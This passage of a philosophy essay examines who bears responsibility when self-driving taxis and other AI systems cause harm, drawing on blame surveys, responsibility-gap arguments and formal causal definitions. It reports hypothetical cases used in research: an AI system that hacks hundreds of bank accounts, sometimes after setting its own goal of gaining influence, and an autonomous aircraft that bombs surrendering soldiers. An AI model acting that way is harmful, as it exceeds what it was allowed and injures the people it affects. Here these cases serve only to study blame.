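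People may blame the human driver too much. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports the finding in its title. It also points out that people who supervise automation for long periods lose track of what is happening and may not have time to recover in an emergency. This fairly describes a safety driver in a car like Uber's, though it doesn't excuse watching television while supervising. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, but the Austin school-bus case comes close to shared control, because a human assistant told the software that there was no active school bus. People who heard about the assistant's mistake might blame the software less for driving past the bus.

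Other studies differ on whether people blame machines more than humans. In a review of the evidence, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report that Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blame humans less than automated systems for driving. But Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision in an agricultural setting. McManus and Rutchick (2019), who studied autonomous vehicles, also pointed to the influence of who has agency and whether the harm comes from an action or a failure to act.

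In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. The staff imagined an ambulance that drives itself while the crew ride along, without needing to touch the steering wheel or pedals. They then chose who would be most responsible for a crash.

| Most responsible party | Ordinary trip | Emergency trip |
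|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

In a survey of staff at one ambulance station, most held the crew responsible for a crash in a self-driving ambulance, although the crew would not be driving. The staff trusted the ambulance less on emergency trips, but 30 of the 34 named the same party for both kinds of trip. They were judging people who do their own job, so professional duty may explain their answers better than any view about machines. One wrote that they would refuse to use automated driving if drivers might be held responsible for crashes while it was on. The survey is weak evidence of what the public would say about an empty taxi, because it covered so few people from a single station and included no details of the crash.

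### The same act by a person and by an AI system

Carro and Lagnado ran the most informative recent experiments on blame, though these didn't involve a car. In their story, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacks into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants from the UK and the US rated from 0 to 100 how much each party was to blame, how much it had caused the losses, and how able it had been to foresee them. In the first study, 50 people gave the AI system an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45 (effect size 0.66). They also thought the AI system was better able than Brown to foresee what would happen.

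In a second study, with about 160 people, blame depended heavily on whether the AI system chose the means, but hardly at all on whether it also chose the goal. When Brown explicitly ordered the hacking, participants gave him a blame score of 87 and the AI system 47. When he asked only for money and the AI system decided to hack, it got 74 and he got 50. When the AI system also set its own goal, to gain influence in society, the scores were nearly the same, at 73 for the AI system and 49 for Brown.

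This is the best experimental support for Danks and Kirby. A taxi also gets its destination from someone else and chooses a path. If people judge taxis as they judged this AI system, many would put most of the blame on the taxi. But participants read that the AI system "took the initiative" and "decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts, so they only had to accept that it made this kind of decision. Danks and Kirby have to argue that a taxi does. Participants might have answered differently if they had read that the software calculated a score for each possible action and carried out the highest-scoring one.

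Carro and Lagnado next swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. These are the average blame scores for whoever did it:

| Instruction | AI system hacks | Human hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Make money | 74 | 94 |

People blamed a human hacker more than an AI hacker for the same act, by 40 points when someone else had ordered it and by 20 points when the hacker had chosen it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the human as freer to refuse. So even people who blame an AI system heavily seem to hold it to a different standard from a person.

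A fourth study also asked people to judge the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI system could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had not done the tests. People judged the developer about equally in both versions. But Brown's request also differed between them. Brown ordered the hacking when the developer knew of the danger, and asked only for money when the developer had skipped the tests. The study therefore cannot isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge, so it doesn't show whether people would judge the two taxi companies with identical software differently because one knew about the mural and the other never thought about it.

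### What a blame score measures

How much people blame one party can depend on which other parties they are asked to rate. In a fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI system into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his average blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. Participants rated each party separately rather than dividing up a fixed amount of blame. A taxi company might therefore be blamed less if it described its planner, validation layer and collision detector as separate systems.

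People who blame "the car" may also mean only that its maker should have done better. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi offered the driving system and its manufacturer as a single answer, so we can't tell which one the fire staff meant. Waytz, Heafner and Epley asked separately about the car, its designers and the company, including whether the car should be destroyed and the engineer punished. The answers were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score.

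Carro and Lagnado's fourth study is some evidence against this interpretation. If people had been using the AI system as a stand-in for its developer, they should have shifted their blame to the developer once they could rate the developer directly. Instead, the AI system's ratings stayed much the same and Brown's fell. At least in the hacking story, people seem to have blamed the software for something beyond what its makers did.

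Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible even when the AI system had the main role. But a gap is troubling partly because people want to blame someone, and their wanting to doesn't show that anyone meets the conditions for blame. The developer in the fourth study was also at fault in both versions, having either ignored the tests or skipped them. A story that tested for a gap would need a developer who had tested carefully and still missed the danger.

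An experiment closer to Danks and Kirby's example would keep the taxi's behaviour at the mural the same and change only what the developer knows and does. In one version the developer knows about the danger, in another skips the tests, and in a third tests thoroughly and finds nothing. If people blamed the taxi most in the third version, they would be reasoning as Danks and Kirby do. Equal blame in all three would mean that people don't consider whether the developer anticipated the behaviour when they blame the taxi.

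### If most people blamed the taxi

Suppose a well-designed survey found that four out of five people blamed the taxi itself, not the company. Whether that would make the taxi responsible depends on a dispute that goes back to Strawson. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2024) describe the dispute as being about which comes first, being responsible or holding someone responsible.

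On one view, an agent is responsible because of facts about the agent, such as what it controls and understands. Reactive attitudes like resentment are at best a good guide to those facts, and sometimes a bad one. The museum visitors who saw more of a mind in random answers are a reason for caution. If this view is right, a survey can show what people believe about the taxi, but not whether they are right, even if four out of five agree.

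On the other view, which Oimann and Tollon trace to Strawson, responsibility consists in our practices of holding one another responsible, and there is no further fact that those practices might fail to match. This makes experiments much more important, because they can help show what rules people follow in applying the concept. Those rules could also change. If people came to resent and forgive taxis as a settled part of life, a philosopher who held this view could not simply dismiss it as a mistake about machines.

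The usual objection is that a whole society could be wrong about who is responsible. If most people began to hold young children morally responsible, it would be absurd to conclude that the children were. Defenders of the second view usually answer that a reaction must also be *fitting*, meaning there must be the right kind of reason for feeling it. This answer is sensible, but it means we can't tell whether people are right to blame the taxi by counting how many do.

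Our practice of holding people responsible includes changing our minds. We stop resenting a man who stepped on our foot when we learn that the train lurched. A score given after reading a short story is only a first reaction. Carro and Lagnado did not ask whether participants resented the AI system, thought it should apologise, or would still blame it after learning that it could not understand what it had done wrong. The students in Nahmias and colleagues' study seemed to connect free will with the ability to feel emotions such as guilt and regret. If that connection is part of our ordinary practice, even someone who thinks that practice determines whether the taxi is responsible has a reason not to blame it.

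## What developers control and can foresee

If the taxi does not deserve blame for hitting someone at the mural, its developers are the obvious people to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which gave the problem its name, argues that blaming developers would often be unjust because the makers of learning machines no longer control what their machines do.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals pass control from the manufacturer to the buyer by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

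A manual cannot describe how a machine will behave if the machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer also could not have prevented every such error, because a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that in cases like this nobody has enough control to be responsible. He also thinks we cannot give up such machines, because simpler ones could not do the work.

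In *Killer robots*, Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has its own reasons for the attack, which is not a targeting error. The programmers are hard to blame because a weapon that learns from experience may act more on what it has learned than on its original program. Oimann and Tollon quote Sparrow as saying that programmers "could neither control nor predict" the results. The commanding officer has only a general influence on the weapon and did not pick the target. Sparrow also rules out blaming the machine, because we cannot punish it. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

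*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) treats a passage from Sparrow's paper as the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow writes that the more autonomous the weapons become, the less we can properly blame the people who designed them or ordered their use. This claim assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But if a woman hires a killer, we blame both of them, even though the killer acts autonomously.

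Sparrow's assumption would not help the taxi's developers even if it were true. He defines an autonomous agent as one whose actions reflect ends that it has, in some sense, chosen for itself. He expects advanced machines to fall into a "grey area", where they are too autonomous for us to blame their programmers but not autonomous enough to bear blame themselves. A taxi that minimises penalties set by its developers isn't in that area. The aircraft in his example also knew what it was doing, whereas the taxi at the mural badly underestimated the danger.

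### How much control developers have

Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use, such as the lift, whose manufacturer could not test in advance the version that would later be running. Waymo trains its software before release, so its developers can test the exact version that will encounter the mural.

But Matthias also says that neural networks are black boxes, whether or not they are still learning. Engineers can show a network examples and see how it responds, but they cannot look inside to find out what it has failed to learn. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty in automated driving. City traffic is too varied, and changes too much, for anyone to specify completely what a car should do in it. A network may rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and only 26% likely in the next,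 even though the two frames look the same to a person. With no driver to take over, the developers have to provide for all the situations that a driver would once have handled.

Developers control the taxi's behaviour in broad ways rather than scene by scene, much as the owner of a bad-tempered dog cannot decide whether it will snap at someone but can decide whether to keep it on a lead. Burton and colleagues mention limiting cars to well-mapped areas, checking one kind of sensor against another, and using machine learning only for narrow tasks with little effect on safety. These measures have drawbacks, since a taxi that stays within a few districts is less useful and extra sensors are expensive. Developers who reject them for those reasons are controlling how much danger the taxi creates.

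Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, describes a worker who presses the start button in a fully automated car factory. The robots find that a part is missing, make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that differs from the design. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the worker entirely responsible, but denies that the robots decided to adapt, because their program provided for adaptation from the beginning. The factory's designers are in a different position from the worker because they built the robots to improvise and knew they would, even though they did not foresee the substitute part.

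### Foreseeing an accident and foreseeing accidents

The taxi's developers can foresee that their taxis will injure people in scenes that nobody thought of, even though they may be unable to foresee that one will hit a particular pedestrian at a particular mural. Suppose, for illustration, that one trip in a million brings a taxi to an unanticipated scene, and that one in a hundred of those trips ends in an injury. The chance of such an injury on any one trip is then 1 in 100 million. If the trips are independent, the chance of at least one such injury in *n* trips is 1 − (1 − 0.00000001)ⁿ.

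| Trips | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 500 million | 5 | 99.3% |

A passenger can reasonably ignore this risk, but a company planning 500 million trips should expect about five injuries. Taxis with the same software will tend to fail at the same murals, so the injuries would come in clusters. The company should still expect about five, but its chance of having none would be higher than the 0.7% it would be if the trips were independent.

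Statisticians can estimate how often something unimagined will turn up, using a method developed by Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. Suppose a company has recorded ten million trips, and ten kinds of scene have appeared exactly once each. The chance that the next trip will bring an unrecorded kind of scene is then roughly ten in ten million, or one in a million. The estimate holds only while the taxis keep driving in similar places, so the company would have to start again in a new city.

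Matthias dismisses statistical prediction in a footnote. He writes that even if a manufacturer knows that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. Heather Roff, who defends a view like Sparrow's, accepts that programmers have a duty to take care, but thinks that to be responsible they would also need some knowledge that the wrongful act would occur.

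These standards are too strict if they require knowledge of the particular event. A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge at night does not know which car he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all. If a brick kills a driver, the man is still responsible for the death, because he knew the kind of thing that might happen and had no good reason to risk it.

Taxi developers have a reason to take risks, since people need to travel. A vaccine manufacturer may know that one patient in a million will have a severe reaction, and we don't blame it for that if the vaccine prevents far more harm and patients know the risk. Developers who foresee five injuries are therefore responsible for deciding that the taxi was worth releasing and for how far they reduced the danger first. Suppose they could have prevented four of the five by making the taxi slow down whenever a person stood near any marking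 it did not recognise, which would have added a few seconds to each trip. They would be to blame for omitting that precaution, even though nobody could say which four people it would have protected.

Matthias comes close to accepting this. In another footnote he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it did not properly advertise the dangers, but he calls that "a different point". He also describes a program that looks for cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. Matthias argues that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if users know about the program's limitations. He may be right, but only because the programmer foresaw this kind of error and made a defensible choice about it, so the example does not show that the programmer lacked control.

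Foresight also matters more when it is specific. Any manufacturer can foresee that something will go wrong somewhere, but knowing only this, its engineers can do little except make the cars drive slowly or keep them off the road. If they foresee that unfamiliar markings will confuse the software, they can add a rule for such markings, and if they foresee murals in particular, they can train the software on murals. We can fairly blame developers for failing to take a precaution only if they knew, or should have known, enough to think of it.

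### Responsibility as a formula

Some researchers have tried to define responsibility precisely enough for a computer to work it out. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) uses causal models, which represent a situation as variables and equations. At the mural, one variable might represent whether the taxi drives on and another whether the pedestrian steps out, with an equation under which a collision happens exactly when both do. To find out what would have happened if the taxi had braked, we set the first variable to "brake" and solve the equations again.

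In Beckers's scheme, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it controlled its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. Beckers assumes that the control condition is always met.

The causal condition builds on the test that Porter and colleagues use, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose two snipers fire at the same man. The first bullet kills him, and the second misses because he is falling. The test correctly counts only the first sniper's shot as a cause. But if the first sniper doesn't fire and the second kills the man, the test also counts the first sniper's *not* firing as a cause, because a chain of such elements connects it to the death: it let the second bullet hit him. Beckers avoids this absurd result by also requiring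 that some alternative action would not have led to the outcome by the same route or part of it. Firing would have killed the man by part of the same route, so not firing no longer counts as a cause.

The last condition depends on the agent's own probabilities. An agent who did *a* meets it if there was some alternative *b* for which one of these is true:

- The outcome was more likely with *a* than with *b*.
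- The outcome was equally likely with both, but *a* was more likely than *b* to be its cause.

The second possibility matters when the outcome seems certain whatever the agent does. Each of ten soldiers in a firing squad may believe that the prisoner will die even if he does not shoot. None of them makes the death more likely, but each could have avoided causing it. A taxi developer might similarly argue that if it had not released its unsafe software, a competitor would have put equally dangerous taxis on the same streets. By Beckers's definition, this argument would not excuse the developer.

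Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blameworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1. They begin with how much more likely the bad outcome was with the agent's action than with an alternative, and count the difference as zero if it was less likely. They then reduce the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

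blameworthiness = difference in probability × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ *N*

*N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger *N* gives cost less weight. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob acted, so the difference in probability is 1, but the enormous cost brings Bob's blameworthiness close to 0. When there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any of them.

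In the invented mural example, the taxi estimates a 0.0005 risk of collision if it drives on, and we assumed that braking always prevents a collision. Driving on caused the collision and was, by the taxi's own estimate, more dangerous than braking. The taxi therefore meets both of Beckers's remaining conditions and is responsible.

But the taxi is responsible only to a very small degree. Beckers calculates the degree by comparing the agent's action with the safest alternative. The degree is the increase in the probability of the outcome, plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight we can choose. If α is 1, the taxi's degree of responsibility is 0.0005 + 0.0005, or 0.001. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, if braking costs 1 more than driving on and *N* is 10, the taxi's blameworthiness is 0.0005 × 0.9, or 0.00045.

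| Risk of driving on | Beckers's degree of responsibility | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005, the taxi's estimate | 0.001 | 0.00045 |
| 0.05, the real risk | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The taxi would have been a hundred times more responsible if it had judged the danger correctly and driven on anyway. This fits how we treat human drivers, since we blame someone who sees a pedestrian and keeps going more than someone who doesn't realise the pedestrian is about to step out, but it doesn't fit Danks and Kirby's argument. The calculation for the taxi leaves out what the developers expected, and the strange paint lowers the taxi's score because it lowered its estimate of the danger.

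The same formulas apply to the developer. Here the outcome is at least one injury in an unanticipated scene during 500 million trips. Suppose the developer released the taxi as it was. It could instead have added the rule about unfamiliar markings, which would have cut the expected injuries from five to one, or cancelled the release. On a scale where *N* is 10, assume that adding the rule has a cost of 1 and cancelling the release has a cost of 8.

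| Alternative | Chance of at least one injury | Reduction from 0.993 | Cost factor | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with the rule | 0.632 | 0.361 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| No release | 0 | 0.993 | 0.2 | 0.199 |

The developer's degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0.325, the higher of the two. The developer is mainly to blame for leaving out a cheap precaution, which seems right. But the figure understates the rule's benefit, because the rule would have reduced the chance of at least one injury by only about a third while preventing four-fifths of the expected injuries.

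The result also depends heavily on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome is an injury on one particular trip, rather than at least one injury in 500 million trips, releasing the taxi raised its probability by only 0.00000001, and the developer's blameworthiness nearly vanishes even though the developer did the same thing. Matthias and Roff describe the harm as a single event, so the developer looks almost blameless, while their critics describe it as a kind of event. The formula works with either description, so we need another reason to choose between them. A good reason to prefer the broader one is that the developer made one decision about the whole fleet rather than a separate decision about each trip.

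By Beckers's definition, the taxi and its developer can both be responsible for the same injury. The developer meets the same conditions as the taxi if it thought there was any chance that releasing the taxi would lead to the injury. The definition does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them, so the taxi's responsibility would not reduce the developer's.

### What the formulas take for granted

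Neither definition can show that the taxi is an agent. Beckers aims to use only a minimal notion of agency, and treats any action that results from an AI system's program running correctly as under the system's control. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the debate about determinism and assume that agents always have choices. Both definitions therefore assume answers to the questions about will, values and understanding that determine whether the taxi can be responsible.

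Beckers's definition would also make a smoke alarm responsible for a death. Suppose an alarm uses a small network to estimate the probability of a fire, gets 0.0005 and stays silent, and someone whom the alarm would have woken dies in a fire. The alarm's silence was a cause of the death, and given the network's estimate, death was slightly more likely if the alarm stayed silent than if it sounded. Anyone who finds it absurd to call the alarm responsible cannot rely on the definition to show that the taxi is responsible. However, Beckers distinguishes responsibility from blame, and holds only that responsibility is necessary for blame.

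Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention also covers simple machines. An agent intends an action if it has at least two options and expects none of the others to be better. By this definition, the taxi intended to drive on at the mural, just as a chess computer intends its moves. It did not intend the collision, since it would have driven on even if doing so could not have hurt anyone.

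The formulas also require the agent to have beliefs. Beckers uses the probabilities that an agent assigned to different outcomes before it acted. The taxi's risk estimate is the natural stand-in for these probabilities, and List's definition would probably count it as a belief. But a poor estimate lowers the taxi's score, so a developer could make its taxi less "responsible" by training it badly.

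Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by sometimes using the probabilities that the agent *should* have had instead of the agent's own. They would do this for a drunk driver who sincerely believes that an accident is unlikely, or a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings.

This works well for developers. The second of the two companies with identical software never opened the email about murals, so it is in much the same position as the doctor. If there had been no email, we would have to decide whether the company should have tested its software on murals anyway before we could apply the formula. People would mainly dispute that question after a crash.

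"Should have had" is hard to interpret for the taxi because, unlike the doctor, who could have read the warnings, it could not have looked for better training examples. If the taxi should have estimated the risk at 0.05, that is because its developers should have trained it to, so the higher score of 0.045 measures their failure.

### Denying, dividing and moving the gap

As Oimann and Tollon explain, Johannes Himmelreich answers Sparrow by arguing that a commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk that it will do harm, and so can fairly be held responsible. The same is true of a developer who decides where taxis drive and how fast. It remains unclear how responsibility for a risk becomes responsibility for an injury. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous taxis, but only one company's taxi hits somebody. Most of us would have something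 further to say to that company.

Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap. Oimann and Tollon read him as saying that our ways of holding one another responsible can adapt to new machines, and that they include asking for answers as well as blaming. After a crash, we could demand an explanation from the developer even if nobody there was at fault. This is true and useful, but a pedestrian may get a full explanation and still not know who deserves blame.

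Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it would be so bad. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) answer the first question precisely. They count someone as responsible for an outcome only if that person could have prevented it whatever anyone else did, and a gap occurs when nobody could have done so. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible by this definition.

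A taxi could produce a gap of this kind without any machine learning. Suppose it will stop at a crosswalk only if one company has marked the crosswalk on the map and another has repaired a faulty sensor. If both fail, each can truthfully say that it could not have prevented the collision by itself, but it would be strange to excuse them both on those grounds. The definition also gives odd results where there is no gap. In one real case, a driver braked for a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry that could not have stopped in time. By this definition, the driver who braked was responsible for the collision, because he could have avoided it by driving on, and the lorry driver was not. The definition covers only the power to prevent a harm, which is different from deserving blame for it.

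Danaher gives a reason to worry about even rare responsibility gaps. People want to punish someone for a serious harm, but sometimes no one is a fitting target, which he calls a "retribution gap". Steven Kraaijeveld replies that the wish to punish is a poor guide to who deserves punishment. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, though we would still need to distinguish those cases from ones where the gap is just a convenient excuse.

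Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think there are four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, the problem Matthias described, nobody is rightly to blame for the harm. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to others why the system acted as it did. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get such an explanation from public authorities. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use the system do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm. These gaps need different remedies. Better records might let a taxi company explain a crash without making anyone culpable for it, and better training for engineers might prevent the next crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also want people to keep meaningful control over AI systems. Calderonio objects that efforts to keep control can undermine the benefits of automation, and a taxi that had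 to ask a person about every unfamiliar marking would indeed be slow.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that the real problem is a gap in control. They hold that some harms machines cause are nobody's fault, and that we can indirectly blame people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators for the rest. A control gap exists when a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk at a morally acceptable level. By this standard, the taxi at the mural has a control gap if a careful driver would have stopped, whether or not anyone foresaw the mural.

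Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's proposal is the most useful of these for developers, because they can use it to identify what to fix before anyone is hurt. It also fits Matthias's view that when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. If that is an ordinary accident, then an injury that happens despite every reasonable precaution could be one too, even when it involves a taxi that learned to drive. The proposal still depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the pedestrians who bear that risk may judge it differently from the company that profits from it.

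## Who answers for a harm that nobody foresaw

A drunk driver may be too drunk to control the car or notice a child in the road, but we still hold him responsible for hitting her because he chose to drink and then to drive. Under this idea, which philosophers call *tracing*, an earlier decision can make someone responsible for a harm even if they lacked control or knowledge when it happened. Several accounts of responsibility for what machines do use this idea, but they differ on whose earlier decision matters and what those people owe.

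### Handing over the task

In another of Porter's examples, Myrtle is again taking its owner, Jacinta, to the supermarket. Trees cast striped shadows across the road, and the sensors take a few seconds to detect a small child who has run out between parked cars. Myrtle alerts Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and the car injures the child.

Porter describes the use of such a car as delegation. Unlike a washing machine, which does what its makers specified, a self-driving car replaces a person in a task that requires decisions, and its makers' instructions only partly settle those decisions. People delegate to it at three levels: Jacinta hands over the driving, regulators approve the car for certain roads, and engineers "bind" it by setting its goals, choosing its training data and testing it. A scientist whose discovery ended up in the software does not count as delegating,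 because she took no part in the decision to delegate.

Starting something does not make a person responsible for everything that follows. Someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. But when people delegate driving to a car, it acts in their place and with their authority. Porter argues that any injury it causes is therefore attributable to them as if they had caused it personally, even if none of them foresaw it. They must answer for their part in the decision, but they may not be to blame.

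To escape blame for an unforeseen harm, the people who delegated the driving must have taken reasonable care. They must also have considered whether the risk was fair, for instance whether the people exposed to it would benefit or could avoid it. Their purpose in delegating must also have been good enough to justify the risk.

Danks and Kirby's taxi was empty when it hit the pedestrian, so no passenger had handed over the driving. The nearest equivalents to Jacinta are the company that sent the taxi out and the person who hailed it. The engineers and regulators have the same roles as before, and the unusual paint on the crosswalk does not relieve them of responsibility.

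The last requirement is very strict. Porter thinks that Jacinta is partly to blame if she took Myrtle out just to enjoy her new toy, but perhaps not if she chose the car because it was safer or polluted less. By this standard, a person who hails a self-driving taxi to go to the cinema could be to blame for an injury on the way. But someone who drives herself there also endangers people for the sake of a film, and endangers them more if the taxi drives more safely than she does. Porter replies that delegation creates a special kind of risk, because the machine may do surprising things that no one can directly control and may hurt people whom a human driver would not have hurt. Engineers should be careful because of this risk, but it is a poor reason to blame a passenger for choosing the safer option.

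The requirement also makes a regulator's blame depend on motive. Porter would blame regulators who approved the cars to show off their country's technology, even after a proper safety assessment. If the approval saved lives, their vanity would reflect badly on them, but it is hard to see why it would give the injured child a stronger complaint. The test works better if we ask whether there was a good enough reason to impose the risk, whatever the regulators' motive.

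### Sharing the cost among users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, would place more of the burden on users. They assume that self-driving cars will be safer than average drivers. If manufacturers had to pay for every crash, they might stop developing cars that would save lives, but if they never had to pay, they would have less reason to improve the cars. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore favour limiting manufacturers' liability without abolishing it. They would not limit the liability of a manufacturer that knowingly sold a dangerous car because fixing it was too expensive, as in the case of the Ford Pinto.

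The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that if self-driving cars halved road deaths, some of the people who still died would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that the relevant measure is each person's risk when the cars are introduced. By the same reasoning, fitting a glued-in windscreen is in every driver's interest, even though it may occasionally delay a rescue. Their reply fails if the cars increase the risk for an identifiable group. Suppose taxis halved injuries across a city but doubled them in one district whose residents had painted murals on their crosswalks. Those residents could fairly say that the city was trading their safety for other people's.

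One way for users to share the burden is a duty to watch the road and intervene, with blame for those who fail. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this duty only if people can fulfil it. German cars had about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, and hardly anyone could stay alert for a danger that rare. Publicly blaming a person for a death she had no real chance of preventing would be a kind of defamation. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi has no such chance.

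Another option is to hold responsible whoever was using the car when it crashed. That person did only what other users do every day, and was unlucky. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that luck could affect how much a driver is to blame, but only if the driver had done something wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that there is no sharp line between a faultless driver and a slightly careless one, since everyone who drives knowingly puts others at risk. It would be absurd for luck to greatly affect how much the slightly careless driver is to blame but make no difference for the faultless one.

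They prefer that all users pay for all crashes, through a tax or compulsory insurance whose amount might depend on distance travelled. Users would pay because they take part in a risky practice, without anyone blaming them.

A taxi passenger owns no car to tax or insure, but the company can collect her share through the fare. In the earlier invented example, a company expected five injuries in 500 million trips. If each injury costs $2 million, her share is 2 cents a trip. She pays it whether or not her taxi hits anyone, and the company can also count the distance the taxi drives empty to reach her.

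It is less clear that she should pay. The company also uses the taxis, to make money, and decides how many to run and with what software. By Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's reasoning, whoever takes part in a risky practice should bear its costs, and that applies to the company at least as much as to her. A common fund would also hide differences between companies. Suppose a second company makes the same number of trips with only one injury. If the two companies share their costs, each pays 1.2 cents a trip. If they pay separately, the first pays 2 cents and the second 0.4. A common fund therefore needs to charge companies according to their safety records, or it will reward the careless one.

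A user might owe more than money. In *Driving with the Machine*, Story (2022) describes riding with Charlie, who supervises his Tesla while it drives itself. Charlie says that he would feel mostly responsible for hitting someone even if he had been paying attention. Story thinks that even a blameless user should feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, and should be willing to apologise or make amends. A taxi passenger is more like someone who asked a friend to collect her from the station, and whose friend hit a cyclist on the way. She may wish that she had walked, and it would be kind of her to visit the cyclist in hospital. But the cyclist could hardly demand an explanation from her, and would have much more reason to demand one from a taxi company.

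### Answering without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people can owe an explanation for a harm even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to tell the parents that the accident was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care.

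Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. A person has it if she caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Support for this comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that reasons don't vanish when we fail to act on them. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. The lorry driver met his obligation to be careful, but the harm he was guarding against happened anyway, so the next best thing he can do is answer for it.

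Many people would be answerable for a taxi crash. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designed software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Together, these choices cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, and adding testers, regulators and safety consultants would not reduce either one's responsibility. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

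An injured pedestrian might find this abundance almost as frustrating as a gap. A dozen people could each truthfully tell her that they did their best, and she could still not know whom to ask for changes. Kiener accepts that the abundance is hard to deal with in practice.

Kiener (2025) also argues that people can *take* responsibility, much as we create an obligation by promising, just by communicating that we mean to. After the crash, the taxi company's chief engineer might tell the pedestrian, "I will answer for this." The engineer would then owe her an explanation, an apology, and an effort to prevent another crash. She could claim these as a right or release the engineer from them. Only someone involved in making or using the taxi could take responsibility this way, because an offer from a stranger would be meaningless or even insulting.

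Nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to accept blame, because blame implies a fault. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that military commanders accept in advance the blame and punishment for whatever their robots do. But a commander who did nothing wrong doesn't acquire a fault by agreeing to this, and one who did something wrong is to blame whether or not she agreed.

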